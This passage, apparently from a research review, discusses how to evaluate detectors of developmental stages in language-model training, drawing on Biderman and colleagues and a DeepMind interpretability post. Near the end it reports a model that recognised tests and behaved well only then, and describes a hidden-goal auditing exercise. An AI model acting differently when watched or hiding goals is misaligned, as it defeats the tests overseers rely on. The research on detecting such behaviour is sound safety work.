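The unflagged intervals are included to test the interpreters. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights, as do saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. If interpreters find equally convincing explanations for the flagged and unflagged intervals, the detector has not helped them, even if its boundaries look sharp.

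A drawback of the artificial skills is that an invented cipher may be more distinct from the rest of the data than anything a model learns naturally. A detector that missed most of the ciphers would probably be no use for subtler changes, but one that caught them all might still miss a slow drift towards deception. Apparent false alarms would also need checking, since some flagged intervals could contain natural changes.

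Another obstacle is cost, which Barez and colleagues say is why researchers seldom manipulate training data at realistic scales. But they cite one project that trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using different filters to remove material related to biological hazards. Experiments of the necessary size are therefore possible. A detection team could also save money by testing its rules on a run that someone else has planned. It would publish the rules beforehand and ask for measurements as training proceeds.

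### Two standards for judging the work

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress in training science by whether researchers can do three things, each harder than the last: predict a model's properties before training ends, and preferably before it begins; intervene when training is heading toward an undesirable result; and design training that reliably produces the properties they want. The paper cites the 2023 agenda approvingly for treating models as processes that change over time, and its main argument contains no criticism of the LLC.

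The two-step method has made some progress towards predicting when stages of training will occur. Four of the five stages in the small language model recurred in every repeat run, so one run could have been used to predict roughly when those four would occur in the next. The free energy formula could in principle predict when a Bayesian learner will switch solutions, but nobody knows in advance what a language model's next solution will be.

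Intervention would require a detector that works during training and some idea of what to change when it flags an interval. The most relevant evidence on how to design such a change is that Wang and Murfet were able to grow or block an induction circuit, but they did not use flagged intervals, and their model was again the small transformer.

Biderman and her co-authors also warn that these abilities are signs of understanding, not the goal. A curve fitted to past runs might predict a property without explaining it. By the same reasoning, a detector that reliably flagged moments in training would be useful, but it would not amount to a science of training unless the interpretation step explained what had formed and why.

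In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends that researchers tie their work to a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for a larger safety goal. The team adopted this approach partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving them on technical measures, such as how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but had learned little about whether they were useful. When the team tested them on practical tasks, they often did worse than simpler methods.

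The post does not assess the two-step method, but the approach it recommends has fairly clear implications for it. The post mentions SLT once, saying that a complex method from that field would be welcome if it verifiably worked. A close match between LLC boundaries and known stages is a technical measure, much like reconstruction accuracy, and does not show what a team could do with the boundaries. The post also sets a higher standard of evidence for work on toy models and tiny language models, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier systems. Its example of a tiny model is GPT-2 Small, which is far larger than the transformers in which researchers have studied LLC stages most closely.

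One of the post's own examples could provide a suitable task. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on its existing tests, because the model was better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. After researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, misalignment appeared in about 8% of cases. A developmental team could try to find when in training the model began to recognise tests, and which data led it to do so. An internal detector might help, because behavioural tests are a poor guide to this problem. The team would have to compare the detector with simpler options, such as reading the model's reasoning at evenly spaced checkpoints or training a probe for test recognition.

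The post's team found sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but concluded that researchers with a clear target do better to build a dataset for it. The same is probably true of studying training, which suggests that a detector is most likely to win such a comparison when its users don't know the target in advance. In a fair task for a detector, they would not be told the target.

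The post describes a precedent in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and blinded teams tried to discover it. The post calls this great work but notes that the teams' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some successful approaches amounted to an elaborate search of the text. A developmental version could give the teams checkpoints and no training data, then measure how much sooner teams with a detector found the goal than teams without one.

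By early 2025, Timaeus had already taken on practical tasks with the UK's AI Security Institute. One was to distinguish models that pass a test by memorising answers from models that have learned a general method. Another was to find out how far someone could compress a model's weights, which affects how easy they are to steal. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* addresses the second task. Both tasks use the LLC to assess a model's complexity, and neither depends on finding transitions, so success would support SLT without showing that the two-step method works.

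Some researchers think practical tests are the wrong guide for early science. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that demanding such an account steers people away from important discoveries. The team accepts that basic research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. As a safeguard, it recommends that researchers set a time limit, usually a few weeks, and then try to show that their findings enable something real. It allows more time when results are slower to arrive, as they would be for anyone who has to train a large model to test a detector.
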